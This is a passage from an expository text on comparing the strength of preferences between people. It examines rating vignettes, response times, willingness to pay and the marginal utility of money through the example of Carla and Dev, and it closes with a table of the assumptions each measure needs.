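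Only the assumption about the descriptions links Carla to Dev. If Carla wants everything three times as strongly as Dev does, and imagines Maria by picturing herself setting out in the rain, the Maria she imagines will also want to run three times as strongly as the Maria he imagines. Carla will still put herself halfway between Paul and Maria. The vignettes can therefore correct for how people use numbers without revealing the difference Jevons had in mind. More detail about what Maria would sacrifice for her run only shows how strongly she wants it compared with the other things she wants.

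Researchers can test part of this. If people disagree about whether Paul or Maria cares more, they can't be reading the descriptions in the same way. For something like eyesight, researchers could also check the corrected ratings against an eye test, but there is no such test for how much somebody wants to run.

Response times can also help with ratings, since two people who both tick "happy" may not be equally happy. Liu and Netzer (2023) used the speed of people's answers to look for such differences. In an online survey, they found support for the assumptions of the usual statistical models of ratings on some common questions but not on others. Comparing groups this way again requires speed to mean the same thing in each group.

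### Willingness to pay

Money is already a shared unit. If Carla would pay up to £30 to run instead of walk, and Dev would pay up to £10 to walk instead of run, we can compare the amounts without a utility scale. Noise matters less than it did for scores, because dividing by the value of money cancels it, as it did for the two groups of commuters.

But the value of money differs between people. For small amounts, what somebody would pay is roughly

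$$\text{willingness to pay}=\frac{\text{preference strength}}{\text{value of an extra pound}}$$

If an extra pound matters three times as much to Dev as to Carla, his offer of £10 and her offer of £30 show equally strong preferences. Tripling all of Carla's utilities, including what money is worth to her, would leave her offer at £30.

We should expect a pound to matter more to some people than to others, most obviously because their wealth differs. A thirsty traveller with only £2 can't offer more than £2 for a drink, however badly he wants it. Using time instead of money has a similar problem. Everyone has 24 hours a day, but an hour in a queue is a bigger sacrifice for a nurse on double shifts than for someone with nothing else to do.

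We can allow for wealth if we know how quickly the value of a pound falls as people get richer. Suppose a pound's value is inversely proportional to income, and Carla earns £60,000 while Dev earns £20,000. If they would value a pound equally on equal incomes, a pound now matters three times as much to Dev. Choices between gambles might show how the value of money falls for each of them, as long as attitudes to risk don't distort the result. But those choices can't show that Carla and Dev would value a pound equally on the same income. Davidson's house seller relies on a similar assumption about her two buyers.

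Argenziano and Gilboa would use just-noticeable differences (jnds) to compare the value of money to different people. A starving person notices what the first dollar buys, but somebody who spends $500 a day would hardly notice another dollar. This is a reason to weight a poor person's dollars more heavily, but only if we assume that jnds are equal.

Economists sometimes apply such weights when they add up a policy's costs and benefits. Hammitt (2026) says in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that the weights are supposed to reflect both differences in how much income affects people's wellbeing and a judgement of social value. A weight that combines the two can help a government choose a policy, but we can't treat it as a measure of how strong anyone's preference is.

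Ng agrees that a dollar is worth more to the poor but thinks governments should usually count dollars equally when they judge a single project. Suppose a project costs the poor $5 million and brings the rich $8 million. If the government also taxes the rich $7 million more and gives the poor $6 million more, both groups end up $1 million better off. He argues that redistributing through taxes wastes less than rejecting profitable projects. If the government makes the transfers, it can judge projects without comparing people's utilities. But he accepts that it still needs such comparisons to decide how much to redistribute.

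### Testing the assumptions

We can use each of these measures to compare the strength of different people's preferences if we assume that it relates to preference strength in the same way for each person. Some of these assumptions are more arbitrary than others, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Measure | What has to be equal between people | Evidence that could count against it |
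|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | the strength of preference in one jnd | jnds change with tiredness while other signs of strength stay the same |
| Response times | how strength affects the speed of a choice | the groups differ in speed on questions where their preferences should be alike |
| Ratings with vignettes | the strength people take each description to mean | people disagree about which imaginary person cares more |
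| Willingness to pay | the value of a pound at the same income | people on the same income differ in debts, dependants or medical costs |

Researchers could also apply several measures to the same people. Suppose Carla's preference comes out twice as strong as Dev's when measured in jnds, but equally strong when measured by their adjusted offers of money. At least one of the measures must then rest on a false assumption. If Carla then slept badly and only the jnd result changed, we would have some reason to trust the money measure more.

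If the measures agreed, that would be some evidence for the assumptions, since it would be a coincidence if Carla's steadiness, speed, use of words and attitude to money all misled us by the same factor. But it wouldn't rule out a single difference that affected all of them. If we triple Carla's utilities, her noise, her decision threshold, the value she places on a pound and the strength of desire she imagines in Maria, all these measures stay the same.
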